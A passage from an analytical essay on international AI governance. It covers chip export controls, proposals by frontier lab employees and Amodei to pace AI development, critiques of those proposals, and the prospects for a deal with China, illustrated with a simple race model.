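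Controls on computing can also reach internal models. The US chip rule of November 2026 already limits which customers data centers can serve. The government could also attach safety conditions, such as protection against theft or reporting of very large training runs, to chips shipped anywhere. That would lower h2 even in countries with no AI law. But this leverage depends on American control of the chip supply, and using it too freely would give other countries a reason to build their own chips.

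*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas to find which most need international agreement, using four factors, including how much harm crosses borders and how easily companies can exploit differences between countries. It finds that agreement would have strong benefits for overseeing companies that provide computing, evaluating models, monitoring incidents and managing risk, and lower or mixed benefits for controlling where chips go. This ranking fits the evidence on Chinese developers, who could get around controls on buying chips by renting them in other countries, so oversight of cloud providers works only if it covers the places where customers can rent.

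An agreement doesn't have to include every country. The United States and China together host more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing, so a rule that covered both would leave few places for frontier development to go. Lancieri expects countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, which would be easier than getting the United States and China to agree. But a club of American allies would leave out China, whose developers worry American lawmakers most.

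### Proposals to slow everyone down

Several recent proposals aim to bind all the leading developers at once. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by 1,224 of them. The letter, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably made it easier for people with different views to sign.

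In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed a three-step plan. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that the United States would not lose its lead under coordinated pacing. The first step matters for the other two because no company or government will slow down for long if it can't check that others are doing the same.

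In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

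Several of these parts regulate development, so Congress would have to apply them to American companies wherever they train models, and rely on the government's power to stop those companies from leaving.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb fixed costs that would burden companies with many small custom models. Lawmakers could address much of this objection by exempting smaller developers, as California and New York did. But an exemption would leave out small models that anyone can download and modify, which VandeHei and Allen note have risks of their own.

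In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A rule that froze the current ranking would benefit the leader. That is a good reason for legislators to write the rule themselves, but not to reject pacing. Amodei partly concedes this in his second essay, where he asks for a law. Companies had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. VandeHei and Allen report that eleven weeks after the first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

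In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Amodei for asserting, rather than arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The criticism matters for the race argument because protecting a careful developer's lead makes the world safer only if that developer can make its system safe in the time it gains.

China is the hardest part of any such plan. The White House and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. It might stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, but no such pact exists yet.

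Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. Tighter chip controls are the obvious way to carry out that threat. On this view, controls are most valuable as something to trade away, whereas Amodei would keep them during and after the talks.

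The race model helps explain the disagreement. Export controls increase the American lead, which lets a careful leader be safer, but they may also increase enmity, which has the opposite effect. If controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader could be as safe as before (0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3 ÷ 0.75 = 0.4). Relaxing the controls in return for a deal would improve safety if enmity fell by a larger proportion than the lead, and if each side could verify that the other was keeping its promises.
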